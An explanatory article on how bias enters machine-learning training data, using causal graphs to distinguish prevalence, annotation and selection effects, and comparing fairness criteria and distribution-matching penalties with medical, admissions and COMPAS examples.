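# How bias enters training data, and which corrections work for which cause

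## What does it mean for training data to be biased?

A machine-learning model learns to predict from many past cases, each with some inputs and a recorded answer. A developer fits the model to reproduce the answers from the inputs. If the cases misrepresent the people on whom the model will later be used, the model will reproduce the misrepresentation, often at the expense of one group more than another. This is usually called dataset bias. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (Jones and Glocker, 2025) distinguishes it from algorithmic bias, meaning the errors of an imperfect model. Dataset bias would show up even in a model with no error on its training data, so a better network does not remove it.

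Suppose a classifier looks for skin cancer in photographs of skin lesions from two groups of patients, one mostly lighter-skinned and one mostly darker-skinned. For each patient, A is the group and X is the photograph, the model's only input. Y* is the true condition, cancer or no cancer, which nobody observes directly. Y is the label on file, perhaps a biopsy result or a dermatologist's opinion. The developer wants to predict Y* but has to train on Y as a stand-in. The model's prediction is f(X).

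### Causal graphs

Cancer might turn up more often in one group's records than in another's because of biology, unequal access to clinics or a careless labelling policy, and the records might look the same in every case. A causal graph shows which explanation one has in mind. Each variable is a point, and an arrow runs from one variable to another if changing the first, with all else fixed, would change the probabilities of the second's values. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) stresses that leaving out an arrow is also a strong assumption, since it rules out any direct effect.

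*No Fair Lunch* (Jones, Castro and colleagues, 2023) explains how to read such graphs with an example in which age causes both bladder cancer and deafness, smoking causes bladder cancer, and there are no other arrows. Deafness and bladder cancer are associated in the population, although neither affects the other, because both are more common in older people. Age is their common cause, or confounder. Among people of the same age, the association disappears.

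Bladder cancer is a collider because arrows from both age and smoking point into it. Conditioning on a collider has the opposite effect from conditioning on a common cause. Age and smoking are independent in this graph, but they would be associated in a study of only cancer patients. If a patient is young, age is a less likely explanation for the cancer, so smoking becomes a more likely one.

Suppose 400 people apply to a college. Half are good at mathematics and half are good at music, and the two talents are independent, so 100 applicants have both talents, 100 have only mathematics, 100 have only music and 100 have neither. The college admits the 300 people with at least one talent. Of the 200 admitted students who are good at mathematics, 100 are also good at music, while all 100 of the other admitted students are good at music. The admissions rule alone has made the two talents negatively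 correlated among students, even though they were independent among applicants.

How cases are selected can also bias a dataset. Castro and colleagues point out that patients get a biopsy only if an examination of the lesion raises suspicion, so a collection of biopsy-confirmed photographs does not represent skin lesions in general. If a patient's group also affects the chance of a referral, both group and disease influence entry into the dataset, which makes entry a collider. Group and disease can then be associated in the records even if they are not associated in the population.

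D-separation is the general rule for reading independence off a graph. A path is any chain of arrows joining two variables, whichever way the arrows point. Conditioning on a variable means holding it fixed or selecting cases by it. A collider blocks a path unless the analyst conditions on the collider or one of its effects. Any other variable along the path blocks it only if the analyst conditions on that variable. If every path between two variables is blocked, the graph d-separates them, and they are statistically independent in any data that the graph generates.

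### Core, group and mixed features

A photograph contains too many pixels to draw an arrow for each. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) instead sorts the content of X by its causal ties alone. Core features are tied only to the outcome, group features only to the group, and mixed features to both. *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness* (Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the split with wildlife pictures, where the label is the species and the landscape serves as the group. The animal's pixels are core, the snow or grass behind it is a group feature, and the colour of a bear's fur, which varies with the habitat, is mixed. In the skin classifier, the shape of the lesion would be core, the tone of the surrounding skin a group feature, and the contrast between lesion and skin a mixed one.

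The three parts are a tool for reasoning. No dataset has its core pixels labeled, so a correction meant to make a model rely on them has to find them indirectly.

Mixed features cause a separate problem when the outcome and the group both affect the image, because a mixed feature is then a collider, a common effect of the two. A faint contrast on dark skin may mean the same as a strong contrast on light skin, so a model that uses the contrast can predict cancer better if it also infers skin tone, even if cancer is equally common in both groups. Veitch and colleagues give an example from film reviews, where the task is to predict the star rating and the genre should not matter. If Adam Sandler tends to appear in good comedies and in bad films of other genres, then genre helps predict the rating in reviews that mention him.

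### A definition of unbiased data

With the features sorted, bias has a short definition. Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, call a distribution unbiased if, once the core features are known, the group features carry no further information about the label:

P(Y | core, group) = P(Y | core).

If 30% of lesions with a particular shape and texture are labeled as cancer in both lighter-skinned and darker-skinned patients, skin tone adds no information about the label, and the data pass. If the figures are 30% and 10%, a model can lower its training error by using skin tone, and ordinary training will push it to do so.

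The simplest graph that meets the definition has three arrows: from A to the group features, from Y* to the core features, and from Y* to Y. No path joins the group features to the label. The joint distribution then breaks up into one factor for each variable given its direct causes:

P(A) · P(Y*) · P(group | A) · P(core | Y*) · P(Y | Y*).

An added arrow from A can open a path by landing on the true condition, on the disease features or on the label, which means that the groups differ in how often the disease occurs, how it looks or how someone records it. Selection can open the same paths without any such arrow. (Jones and colleagues use only two kinds of feature, those the disease causes and those the group causes. An arrow from A into the disease features counts in their scheme as a bias; in the three-part split it turns core features into mixed ones.)

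The definition covers only the data, so a badly trained model can still serve one group worse after learning from an unbiased dataset. The definition is also morally neutral. Age is a real risk factor for Alzheimer's disease, so brain scans from patients of many ages count as biased if patients are grouped by age, but Jones and colleagues argue that a model should use the signs of age in the scan. Their rough test for telling such cases from unfair ones is whether the causal path would still exist in an imagined unbiased setting where the model might run. The link between age and Alzheimer's would still exist there, while a habit of under-diagnosing one group hopefully would not.

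### Causal and anti-causal tasks

The direction of the arrow between X and Y matters as much as the arrows out of A. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) distinguishes causal tasks, which predict an effect from its causes, from anti-causal tasks, which predict a cause from its effects. Anti-causal tasks are very common. Reading handwritten digits is one, because a person's intention to write a 7 produces the image, and the program predicts the intended digit from that image.

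Castro and colleagues offer a practical test, which is to ask whether the label would have been different if someone had digitally edited the image before it was labeled. Predicting biopsy results from photographs is anti-causal, because editing a photograph cannot change a biopsy result. Predicting a dermatologist's verdict of "benign" or "suspicious" is causal if the dermatologist reached it by looking at the photograph, because an edit could change the verdict. The same photographs and the same disease can therefore belong to either kind of task, depending on where the labels came from. The test is harder to apply to some labels. For example, a radiologist's report seems to follow from the scan, but the radiologist may have relied more on a blood test.

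Schölkopf and colleagues explain why direction matters by assuming that the mechanism that turns a cause into its effect carries no information about how often each value of the cause occurs. In a causal task, P(Y | X) is such a mechanism. A clinic with an unusual mix of lesions changes P(X), but the dermatologist's way of judging a given photograph can stay the same, and so can the best predictor of that judgement. In an anti-causal task, the stable mechanism is P(X | Y), and P(Y | X) shifts whenever the disease becomes rarer or more common. Suppose a visual sign appears in 90% of cancers and 10% of harmless lesions. If half of all lesions are cancers, a lesion with the sign has a 90% chance of being a cancer. If one in ten is a cancer, that chance falls to 50%, even though the sign is still as common in cancers and in harmless lesions as before.

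The direction of causation also determines which variables are independent in the data. Suppose the group A and the label Y share a common cause, and there are no mixed features. In the anti-causal graph, the core features depend on A through Y, so conditioning on Y makes them independent of A. In the causal graph, Y is a collider because both the core features and the common cause affect it. The core features are therefore independent of A, but conditioning on Y makes them dependent. Schrouff and colleagues base their analysis of data balancing on this difference.

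### Three measures of group difference

Developers auditing a model have counts, but rarely a causal graph. The table below gives invented results for a classifier that flags patients as likely to have cancer, with 100 patients in each group. "Cancer" and "healthy" refer to the recorded label Y.

| Group | Cancer, flagged | Cancer, not flagged | Healthy, flagged | Healthy, not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
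| First | 40 | 10 | 5 | 45 |
| Second | 16 | 4 | 8 | 72 |

Demographic parity requires predictions to be independent of group, which means the classifier must flag the same share of each group. It flags 45% of the first group and 24% of the second, so it doesn't meet this requirement.

Equalized odds requires predictions to be independent of group among people with the same label. The classifier satisfies this criterion because it catches 80% of cancers in both groups (40 of 50 in the first and 16 of 20 in the second) and wrongly flags 10% of the healthy people in each. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016), which introduced the criterion, favors it because a perfectly accurate classifier always satisfies it. A perfect classifier would not satisfy demographic parity here, since it would flag 50 people in the first group and 20 in the second.

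Calibration instead requires labels to be independent of the group among people with the same prediction. In the first group, 40 of 45 flags are correct (89%), compared with 16 of 24 (67%) in the second, so the classifier fails this test too. A doctor who gave every flag the same weight would be overconfident about the second group.

Changing a classifier to meet one fairness criterion tends to make it fail another. To reach demographic parity by changing only the second group's predictions, the classifier would have to flag 21 more people in that group. Only 4 of the unflagged people there have a cancer label, so at least 17 of the new flags would go to people without one, and equalized odds would fail. *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness* (Anthis and Veitch, 2023) cites known theorems showing that no classifier can meet all three criteria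 outside special cases, such as groups with equal rates of the outcome. The paper focuses more on a fourth criterion, counterfactual fairness, which requires that the prediction would have been the same had the person belonged to another group. This can't be verified from a table of counts alone.

All of these calculations use Y because it is the label recorded in the file. If 12 of the 72 unflagged patients recorded as healthy in the second group actually had cancer, the classifier would have caught 16 of the group's 32 true cancers, or 50% instead of 80%, but it would still pass the audit for equalized odds.

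### Three aims for a correction

Many published methods are meant to correct for bias, but their test results often seem to contradict one another. Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues attribute much of this to researchers pursuing different aims without stating them.

Some researchers prioritize equal rates across groups, by one of the measures above, over accuracy. This can make a classifier much less accurate. One that flagged nobody, for example, would satisfy both demographic parity and equalized odds. Real methods sometimes achieve equality by performing worse for some or all groups, an effect known as levelling down. In medical diagnosis, this seems to benefit no one.

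Others want the best accuracy for every group on new data that resemble the training data. Any bias in the training set is then also in the test set, so a model that exploits it scores higher. If the path from group to label is legitimate, as it is from age to Alzheimer's disease, this is the right aim, and ordinary training, which minimises average error, is a reasonable way to pursue it.

The remaining aim is the best accuracy on an unbiased target, a population in which the unwanted link is absent. A model that exploited the link is less accurate there. Schrouff and colleagues trained networks to tell whether a handwritten digit was smaller or larger than 5, after adding a strip of noise whose colour was strongly associated with the answer. Accuracy was 93.7% on data with the same association and 71.7% on data without it. In the worst-served subgroup of the data without the association,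 accuracy was 38.0%, well below chance.

A small experiment by Anthis and Veitch shows how much judgments of a single correction can vary. They took a standard dataset for predicting income, added a simulated group attribute A, and corrupted labels in one of the two groups. They then compared an uncorrected model, which used A as well as the other features X, with one built to be counterfactually fair.

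| Test data | Uncorrected model | Corrected model |
|---|---|---|
| Like the training data | 82.8% | 77.0% |
| Unbiased target | 80.3% | 82.0% |

The correction lowered the model's score by almost six percentage points on data like the training data and raised it by a little under two on the unbiased target, though a model trained directly on the target reached 86.7%. On equal rates, the corrected model came within a tenth of a percentage point of demographic parity, but its calibration gap between the groups was 0.82 on a scale that ends at 1. The data are partly synthetic and the gain is modest, so the experiment is weak evidence that the method is worth using. It is quite good evidence that judging whether a correction works requires specifying the aim and, for equal rates, the measure as well.

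Stating the third aim also requires describing the target, which means judging which causal paths should remain. Jones and Glocker include that judgement in their definition of the fairest model, which is the one that performs best on data with all unfair paths, and only those, removed. Such data may not exist. Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues observe that a developer who had an unbiased dataset could train on it and skip the correction. Some researchers therefore test corrections against this aim using synthetic data with known biases, and others deliberately add a bias to real data.

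## How does bias get into training data?

In the simplest unbiased graph, the group A affects only the group features. If A also affects the true condition, the disease features and the label, the joint distribution becomes

P(A) · P(Y* | A) · P(group | A) · P(core | Y*, A) · P(Y | Y*, A).

A now appears in three factors that did not contain it before. *No Fair Lunch* (Jones et al.) names a disparity after each factor.

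| Disparity | Arrow | What differs between groups | Medical example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | A → Y* | P(Y* \| A), how common the condition is | Unequal access to skin clinics |
| Presentation | A → core features | P(core \| Y*, A), how the condition looks | Ultrasound referral at different disease stages |
| Annotation | A → Y | P(Y \| Y*, A), how people with the same condition get labeled | Labels extracted from reports in different languages |

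Any one of these can make a dataset biased.

The prevalence example is a classifier that predicts biopsy results from photographs of skin lesions. The dataset includes only patients who can get to a dermatology clinic, and access to care differs by race. If poor access keeps some of one group's cancer patients away, the clinic's records understate how common cancer is in that group, and a model trained on them will tend to under-diagnose its members. This problem is comparatively easy to correct because cancers look the same in both groups, so the model can still learn to recognize them even though it learns the wrong base rate. Jones and colleagues think resampling could work in principle, and that targeted data collection might remove the disparity altogether.

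In the ultrasound example, clinics in different regions refer patients for scans at different stages of disease. Under the same diagnosis, one region's scans mostly show early disease and another's mostly show advanced disease. Each region's scanners also leave recognisable traces in the image, so a model can detect where a scan came from and learn a separate rule for each region. Those rules stop working where all clinics follow the same referral policy. Jones and colleagues doubt that any general remedy exists today apart from collecting better data.

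They also suspect that unnoticed presentation disparities explain some puzzling failures of correction methods. For example, one image benchmark links colour to object type by turning some of the pictures grey. A method that trained models to ignore this link made them less accurate, possibly because removing the colour also changes how the objects look. The model then could not discard the group information without losing some of what it needed to recognise the objects.

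In the annotation example, a language model labels an archive of chest X-rays by extracting a diagnosis from each X-ray's written report. If its developers trained it mostly on English, it will make more mistakes on Spanish reports, so patients with the same disease will get different labels in different hospitals. The X-ray classifier isn't given the reports, but it can learn to recognise a hospital's scanner and reproduce the mistakes in that hospital's labels.

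Labels can also be wrong without a clerical error. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) describes a widely used American algorithm meant to find patients with high health needs. Its developers used healthcare costs as a stand-in for need, and the algorithm favored white patients over Black patients. The cost figures could all have been accurate, but the label (Y) measured cost instead of need (Y*).

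### Selection

Selection is a fourth route. Let S = 1 mean that a person enters the dataset. A model learns only from people with S = 1, among whom the rate of the condition is

P(Y* = 1 | A, S = 1) = P(Y* = 1 | A) · P(S = 1 | Y* = 1, A) / P(S = 1 | A).

Two groups with the same true rate of a condition will have different rates in the data if having the condition changes the chance of being included more in one group than in the other. A group's small size does not cause this difference. A model may perform poorly on a small group because it has too few examples, but the group's records can still give the right rate.

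Jones and colleagues treat selection as another way for each of the three disparities to arise, alongside a direct causal arrow. Their access-to-care example is a selection effect, since the dataset contains only people who reached a clinic. It is still useful to count selection separately, because the records in the dataset may all be correct, and the repair then requires information about the people who are missing from it.

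Anthis and Veitch distinguish two kinds of selection. In selection on label, people's group and outcome both affect whether they enter the dataset. Their example is a dataset of laboratory tests, where people with a disease are more likely to have been tested, and so are people of higher socioeconomic status. In selection on predictors, people's group and the inputs used for prediction affect whether they enter the dataset. For instance, a bank that wants to predict loan repayment has data only on its own customers, and people's finances and group may both influence whether they become customers.

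Selection on predictors is much less harmful than it looks. Group and repayment may be associated among the bank's customers, but among customers with the same finances, group adds no information about repayment. The data therefore meet the definition of an unbiased distribution, and a model that has the financial data predicts no better by also using group. The experiments by Anthis and Veitch are consistent with this. After selection on predictors, their uncorrected and corrected models both scored 87.0% on the unbiased target. After selection on label, the corrected model scored slightly higher than the uncorrected one, at 86.6% versus 85.7%.

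### Other names for the same routes

A third vocabulary comes from research on models that have to work on data from new sources, such as a hospital that was not in the training set. Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma (2022), in *Modeling the Data-Generating Process Is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, call A an attribute and sort attributes by their relation to the label:

- An independent attribute has no relation to the label. In one dataset of tissue slides, hospitals stain their slides differently, but the hospital is unrelated to whether a slide contains a tumour.
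- A causal attribute is an effect of the label. In the Waterbirds benchmark, researchers chose a land or water background for each picture according to the type of bird.
- A confounded attribute shares a common cause with the label.
- A selected attribute affects entry into the dataset, and so does the label.

The table matches these terms with the other two sets.

| What happens | Jones and colleagues | Anthis and Veitch | Kaur and colleagues |
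|---|---|---|---|
| The condition is more common in one group | Prevalence disparity | Excluded by assumption | Confounded, if the two share a cause; otherwise no term |
| The condition looks different in one group | Presentation disparity | Excluded by assumption | No term |
| People with the same condition get different labels | Annotation disparity | Measurement error | No term |
| Group and outcome affect entry | Prevalence disparity, through selection | Selection on label | Selected |
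| Group and inputs affect entry | Unbiased by their definition | Selection on predictors | No term |
| The outcome affects the attribute | No separate term | Excluded by assumption | Causal |
| Attribute and outcome are unrelated | Unbiased | No term | Independent |

Many of the gaps come from the papers' assumptions. Anthis and Veitch assume that the link between group and outcome is "purely spurious", meaning that neither affects the other and there are no mixed features. In their running example, race affects whether the police report and prosecute a crime, but not whether a person commits one. The assumption rules out cases like age and Alzheimer's disease.

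Kaur and colleagues have no separate symbol for the true condition, and in their graphs an attribute never causes the label, so they cannot describe an annotation disparity. In a dataset of online comments labeled as toxic or not, they classify the demographic groups mentioned as confounded with the label. That may be right if hostile discussions tend to be about certain groups. But if raters judged a comment more harshly because it mentioned a group, the graph would need an arrow from the mention to the label, which their scheme leaves out.

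The word "causal" is also easy to misread. In a causal task, the inputs cause the label, but a causal attribute is one that the label causes. A diagnosis doesn't cause a person's race or age, so causal attributes are more often things like backgrounds, equipment or wording.

Even within one set of terms, it can be debatable which term applies. Kaur and colleagues classify body position as confounded in medical images where patients who were lying down were more likely to be ill. But if illness keeps a patient in bed, position is an effect of illness, which would make it a causal attribute. The distinction matters because the two types imply different independence constraints.

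### Three explanations for one gap

Suppose a skin lesion dataset contains 700 patients from each of two groups. In group 0, 210 patients (30%) are labeled as having cancer, and the group's records are accurate and complete. In group 1, 140 patients (20%) are labeled as having cancer. At least three explanations fit group 1's figures.

| Explanation | True cancers in group 1 | What reached the file |
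|---|---|---|
| True rates differ | 140 of 700 people (20%) | Everyone, with correct labels |
| Labels are wrong | 210 of 700 people (30%) | Everyone, but with a third of the cancers (70) recorded as healthy |
| Cases are missing | 240 of 800 people (30%) | All 560 healthy people, but only 7 in 12 of those with cancer (140) |

Under each explanation, the file ends up with 140 cancer labels and 560 healthy labels, so the developer can't use the counts to tell which explanation is true. Whether the photographs could help is a separate question. The developer needs to know because each explanation calls for a different response.

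If the true rates differ, the data need no repair. Forcing the model to flag 30% of each group would make it flag at least 70 people in group 1 who do not have cancer, even if the model were otherwise perfect.

If labels are wrong, somebody has to re-examine the 560 patients recorded as healthy, or estimate how often the clinic misses a cancer and correct for it. Recruiting another 700 patients through the same clinic would not help, because it would add about 70 more missed cancers. It might even do harm, since *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) reports that when labels are biased against a vulnerable group, adding more of its members to the training set can make the outcome worse for them. The paper advises developers to look for several possible target variables instead of relying on one.

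If cases are missing, re-examining the labels would not help, because all 700 are correct. The developer has to find the missing patients or give more weight to the recorded cancers. Counting each of group 1's recorded cancers as 12/7 of a case raises the total from 140 to 240 and restores the true rate of 30%. This weighting works only if the missing cancers look like the recorded ones.

The same weights would do harm if the explanation behind them were wrong. If the real problem is wrong labels, the 70 missed cancers are still labeled healthy after weighting, so the model still learns that lesions like them are harmless. The weighted file has 240 cancer labels out of 800, which looks like the correct rate, but 310 of the 800 weighted cases (39%) are really cancers. If the true rates differ between the groups, the weights make the model overestimate the cancer rate in group 1, at 1.5 times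 its real value.

A gap can also have several causes at once. Suppose group 1's true rate is 24%, or 168 of its 700 patients, and the clinic records 28 of those cancers as healthy. The file again shows 140 cancers. Six points of the ten-point gap are now real and four come from labelling errors, so a method that closed the whole gap would overcorrect. *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) tests a method for such mixtures. The developer writes the assumed bias into a probabilistic program, which the model uses during training. When true rates differed and simulated label errors widened the difference, the method mostly removed the part due to the errors. Other corrections in the paper's main comparison generally made predictions more equal, but their accuracy on unbiased data was limited. The program needs an estimate of how often the errors occur, which a developer may not have.

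### Fair and unfair paths

If the clinic establishes that the true rates differ, the developer still has to decide whether the model should use the difference. Jones and colleagues treat this decision as a separate step, after identifying the causal path and before choosing a correction. They pair each of their three examples with one they consider fair despite the same kind of disparity.

The link between age and Alzheimer's disease is an example of a fair prevalence disparity. Breast cancer is an example of a fair presentation disparity, since it can look different in men and women because of natural differences in breast density. An example of a fair annotation disparity is osteoporosis, a loss of bone density that becomes more common with age. Doctors consider a patient's age when choosing between similar diseases, so two people with the same scan may reasonably receive different diagnoses.

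Even when a path is fair and ordinary training is appropriate, the model may not be able to infer the group well from the image. Jones and colleagues suggest supplying the group directly in that case, much as a doctor would want to know a patient's age. In the breast cancer case, they warn against treating unequal accuracy as proof of a bad model, since the disease may be harder to detect in one group. In the osteoporosis case, they advise checking that the hospitals using the model apply the same diagnostic criteria as the hospitals that supplied the data.

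Besides asking whether a disparity will persist where the model is used, they suggest asking whether a known biological mechanism explains it and whether a medical ethicist would approve of using the sensitive information. The answers can conflict. For example, unequal access to care may well persist after deployment, and a model that took it into account might be more accurate for the patients who come in. That would not make the unequal access fair, so persistence is a poor guide to what the model should do.

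University admissions show how much can depend on the judgement. *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (Chiappa, 2019) discusses an alleged case of sex bias in graduate admissions at Berkeley, where women were rejected more often than men because they applied more often to departments with low admission rates. Gender could affect admission directly, if the college treated men and women with the same qualifications differently within a department, or indirectly, through the choice of department.

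The direct path is clearly unfair. Chiappa and Isaac (2019), in *A Causal Bayesian Networks Viewpoint on Fairness*, argue that the indirect path could be fair or unfair. The college might reasonably say it isn't responsible for where people apply. Someone concerned with society as a whole might object that women had been discouraged from applying to certain departments. And if the college had lowered admission rates in some departments because women favored them, the path would be unfair on the college's part too. The causal graph and the admission figures could be the same in all these cases.

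Chiappa and Isaac apply the same reasoning to COMPAS, a tool that American courts have used to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. In data from Broward County, Florida, the recorded reoffending rate was 52% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. Among defendants with no recorded reoffence, the tool had rated 44.9% of Black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants as medium or high risk. The news organisation ProPublica considered this evidence of bias. The developer replied that the scores were calibrated, since defendants in the same risk category reoffended at about the same rate regardless of race.

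Both sides measured errors against the recorded label. Chiappa and Isaac point out that police patrol some neighborhoods much more heavily than others, often those with many non-white and low-income residents, so race can affect whether an offence leads to an arrest. Jones and colleagues would call this an annotation disparity. A tool that predicted the records perfectly would satisfy both equalized odds and calibration while reproducing any unfair influence of race on the records, so neither criterion can settle whether COMPAS is fair. Working out how much of the 13-point difference comes from policing would require a measure of offending that does not depend on arrests.

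### Path-specific fairness

Counterfactual fairness treats every effect of the group on a decision as a problem. Chiappa's path-specific version applies the same test only along the paths that somebody has judged unfair. In the admissions example, let a stand for female and a′ for male, and let D(a) be the department that a particular woman chose. Write f(a, D(a)) for the college's decision about her. If only the direct path is unfair, the decision is fair when

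f(a′, D(a)) = f(a, D(a)).

The left side is the decision she would have received if the college had treated her as a man but she had still applied to the same department. Full counterfactual fairness would use f(a′, D(a′)) on the left, which also changes the department to the one she would have chosen as a man. *What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning* (2022) notes that the two definitions are the same if every path is unfair.

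Suppose a woman with a test score of 70 applies to a department that requires 80 and is rejected. The department would also have rejected a man with the same score, so the decision is path-specifically fair. But suppose she would have applied to a department that requires 60 if she had been a man. She would then have been admitted, so the decision is not counterfactually fair.

Chiappa's method for achieving path-specific fairness is to correct the inputs that the group has unfairly affected. Suppose interviewers rate women 10 points lower than equally good men, so that

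rating = 70 − 10A + e,

where A is 1 for women and 0 for men, and e is whatever is particular to the applicant. A woman with a rating of 68 has e = 8. The method keeps her 8 points, removes the penalty and gives the model a rating of 78. An earlier approach averaged over the ratings, which in this example would give her 70, the same as every other applicant. Chiappa's main argument for correcting individual inputs is that averaging throws away information about the person, which can make predictions less accurate.

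The correction is only as accurate as the equation. If the real penalty also depended on the applicant's age, the estimate of e would include part of that penalty, and some of the bias would remain in the corrected rating. Chiappa addresses this by training a neural network to estimate the personal part while reducing that estimate's dependence on the group. An unobserved common cause can be a more serious problem, because it can make the effect along a path impossible to estimate from the data.

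The definition also requires a clear idea of what it would mean for a person to belong to another group. Anthis and Veitch give the example of Bob, a hypothetical Black defendant. If Bob were white, he might have been born to white parents, or his parents might themselves have been born to white parents. He might have grown up in the same neighborhood or a different one. His education, job history and arrest record would differ across these versions, and so might the prediction. Anthis and Veitch do not try to resolve the ambiguity, and they note that philosophers and epidemiologists have not settled it either.

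Images add a practical difficulty because a photograph has no separate entries for a department or an interview rating. When Jones and colleagues wrote *No Fair Lunch* in 2023, they knew of no image-analysis method that could preserve a fair path and remove an unfair one in the same dataset.

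## Which constraint should a model satisfy under each causal graph?

Once a developer knows how bias entered the data and which causal paths are unfair, the natural goal is a model that uses only the core features. The developer can't select these features directly, but the causal graph implies that they are independent of the group A, either overall or only among people with the same label, depending on the graph. Anything calculated from the core features alone must have the same independence. The developer can measure whether the model's output has it, and penalise the model during training if it does not.

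Veitch and colleagues developed this approach from stress tests of language models. A tester changes "tasty Mexican food" to "tasty Indian food" in a review and checks that the predicted sentiment stays the same. Let X(a) be the input as it would have been if A had taken the value a. A model is counterfactually invariant if

f(X(a)) = f(X(a′)) for all values a and a′.

A model is counterfactually invariant exactly when its output depends only on the core features, the part of X that A does not affect. If A is a characteristic such as race or sex, counterfactual invariance is the same as counterfactual fairness.

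### Reading the constraint off the graph

We assume for now that the labels are correct, so Y and Y* are the same, and that A and Y are associated through a common cause, selection, or both.

In an anti-causal task, the only arrow that touches the core features comes from Y. Every path from the core features to A therefore starts

core ← Y …

and Y cannot be a collider on it, because the first arrow points away from Y. Conditioning on Y blocks every such path, so the core features are independent of A given Y. A model that uses only core features must then satisfy equalized odds. It need not satisfy demographic parity, because without conditioning on Y a path such as core ← Y ← common cause → A stays open. The cancer classifier tabulated in the first section met equalized odds but not demographic parity for this reason, because the groups' cancer rates differed.

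In a causal task, the arrow runs from the core features into Y. With a common cause and no selection, the paths to A are

core → Y ← common cause → A

core → Y ← mixed ← A.

Y is a collider on both paths, so both are blocked unless we condition on Y. The core features are therefore marginally independent of A, and the model must satisfy demographic parity. Equalized odds will generally fail because it conditions on Y, which opens the paths.

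For example, suppose a website predicts from a review's text whether readers will find it helpful, and the prediction should not depend on the review's sentiment. Half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones are detailed. Readers mark 80% of detailed positive reviews and 40% of brief positive reviews as helpful, but 60% of detailed negative reviews and 20% of brief negative reviews, because the products that attract positive reviews also attract generous readers. A model that predicts "helpful" for detailed reviews and "unhelpful" for brief ones satisfies demographic parity, since it predicts "helpful" for half of each group. Of the reviews that readers marked helpful, however, it identifies 67% of the positive ones and 75% of the negative ones, so it violates equalized odds even though it ignores sentiment.

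Selection on the label changes the causal case. If Y and A both affect entry into the dataset, S, there is a path

core → Y → S ← A.

The dataset contains only people with S = 1, which conditions on the collider S and opens the path through it, so demographic parity no longer follows. Conditioning on Y blocks this path, because Y is not a collider on it, but also opens any path on which Y is a collider. Equalized odds therefore follows only if A and Y have no common cause and the association between them is purely spurious. Formally, "purely spurious" means that, given the core features and A, the rest of X adds no information about Y. If a causal task has both a common cause and selection on the label, neither independence holds in general.

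| Task | Why A and Y are associated | Constraint on the output |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-causal | Common cause, selection or both | Independent of A given Y |
| Causal | Common cause only | Independent of A |
| Causal | Selection on label only, purely spurious | Independent of A given Y |
| Causal | Common cause and selection on label | Neither, in general |

*Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (2023) extends the method to other graphs by using adjustment sets. Conditioning on the variables in such a set removes every non-causal association between A and the output. An invariant output does not causally depend on A, so no association should remain after conditioning.

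All of this assumes that the core features and A are not linked by another route. Veitch and colleagues warn that if the two have a common cause of their own, the constraint will make the model discard more information than it should.

### A penalty on the distance between distributions

To enforce a constraint, the developer must measure how far the model is from satisfying it. Comparing average outputs isn't enough. If everyone in one group scores 0.5, while half of the other group scores 0.1 and half scores 0.9, both averages are 0.5 but the scores still depend on the group.

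Maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, compares the averages of many functions of the score instead. For two distributions P and Q,

MMD(P, Q) = the largest value of [average of ω under P − average of ω under Q],

where ω ranges over a large family of functions. In the example, the squared distance from 0.5 averages 0 in the first group and 0.16 in the second, so it exposes the difference. For a rich enough family, the MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

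Training minimises the average error plus a penalty weighted by λ. For demographic parity, the penalty is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between the model's outputs for the two groups. For equalized odds, it is the sum of two such MMDs, one computed among people with Y = 0 and the other among people with Y = 1.

Veitch and colleagues tested both penalties on Amazon clothing reviews with BERT, a language model. In one anti-causal experiment, they added one of two meaningless suffixes to common words such as "the", and made the suffix correlate with the star rating in the training data. They then swapped the suffixes and measured how often the predicted rating changed. The equalized odds penalty, which matches the anti-causal graph, cut this rate to 1.4%. The demographic parity penalty cut it to 2.8% at best, and strong versions of that penalty greatly reduced accuracy.

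A second experiment used the sentiment of real reviews as A and swapped positive adjectives for negative ones. Some models predicted a review's helpfulness, which is a causal task, and others predicted whether the product had a "clothing" tag, which is an anti-causal task. In each task, the penalty that matched the causal graph made predictions less sensitive to the swaps. The demographic parity penalty made the anti-causal model more sensitive than it was with no penalty.

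Image experiments support the same conclusion, though they also suggest that the benefits are limited. *Towards Learning an Unbiased Classifier from Biased Data* (Reimers, Bodesheim and colleagues, 2021) studies a graph in which a hidden signal determines the label and is also linked to an irrelevant feature in the training data. The paper proves for the linear case that the best classifier's output is independent of the irrelevant feature given the label, but not unconditionally. It then reports tests on networks trained to tell cats from dogs in images where fur colour was linked to species, with a penalty based on a measure of dependence other than the MMD. At all ten levels of bias, conditioning the penalty on the label gave higher accuracy on unbiased test images than leaving it unconditional. But compared with a network with no penalty, the conditional version gained at most 1.8 percentage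 points and did slightly worse at two levels, while the unconditional version lost as much as 4.1 points.

### Why a constraint is not a guarantee

Every counterfactually invariant model satisfies the constraint from its graph, but a model can satisfy the constraint without being invariant, because the constraint compares distributions rather than checking each individual's counterfactual outcome. Suppose a college has 100 male and 100 female applicants, and half of each group is talented. If it admits the talented men and the untalented women, the admission rate is 50% for both groups, so demographic parity holds exactly. Yet every applicant would have received the opposite decision as a member of the other sex.

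Veitch and colleagues also point out that the output can be independent of A in the data even though A affects it. This can happen, for instance, if some values of A never occur in training or if the graph omits a common cause of A and X. They regard this as a basic limit of data without observed counterfactuals.

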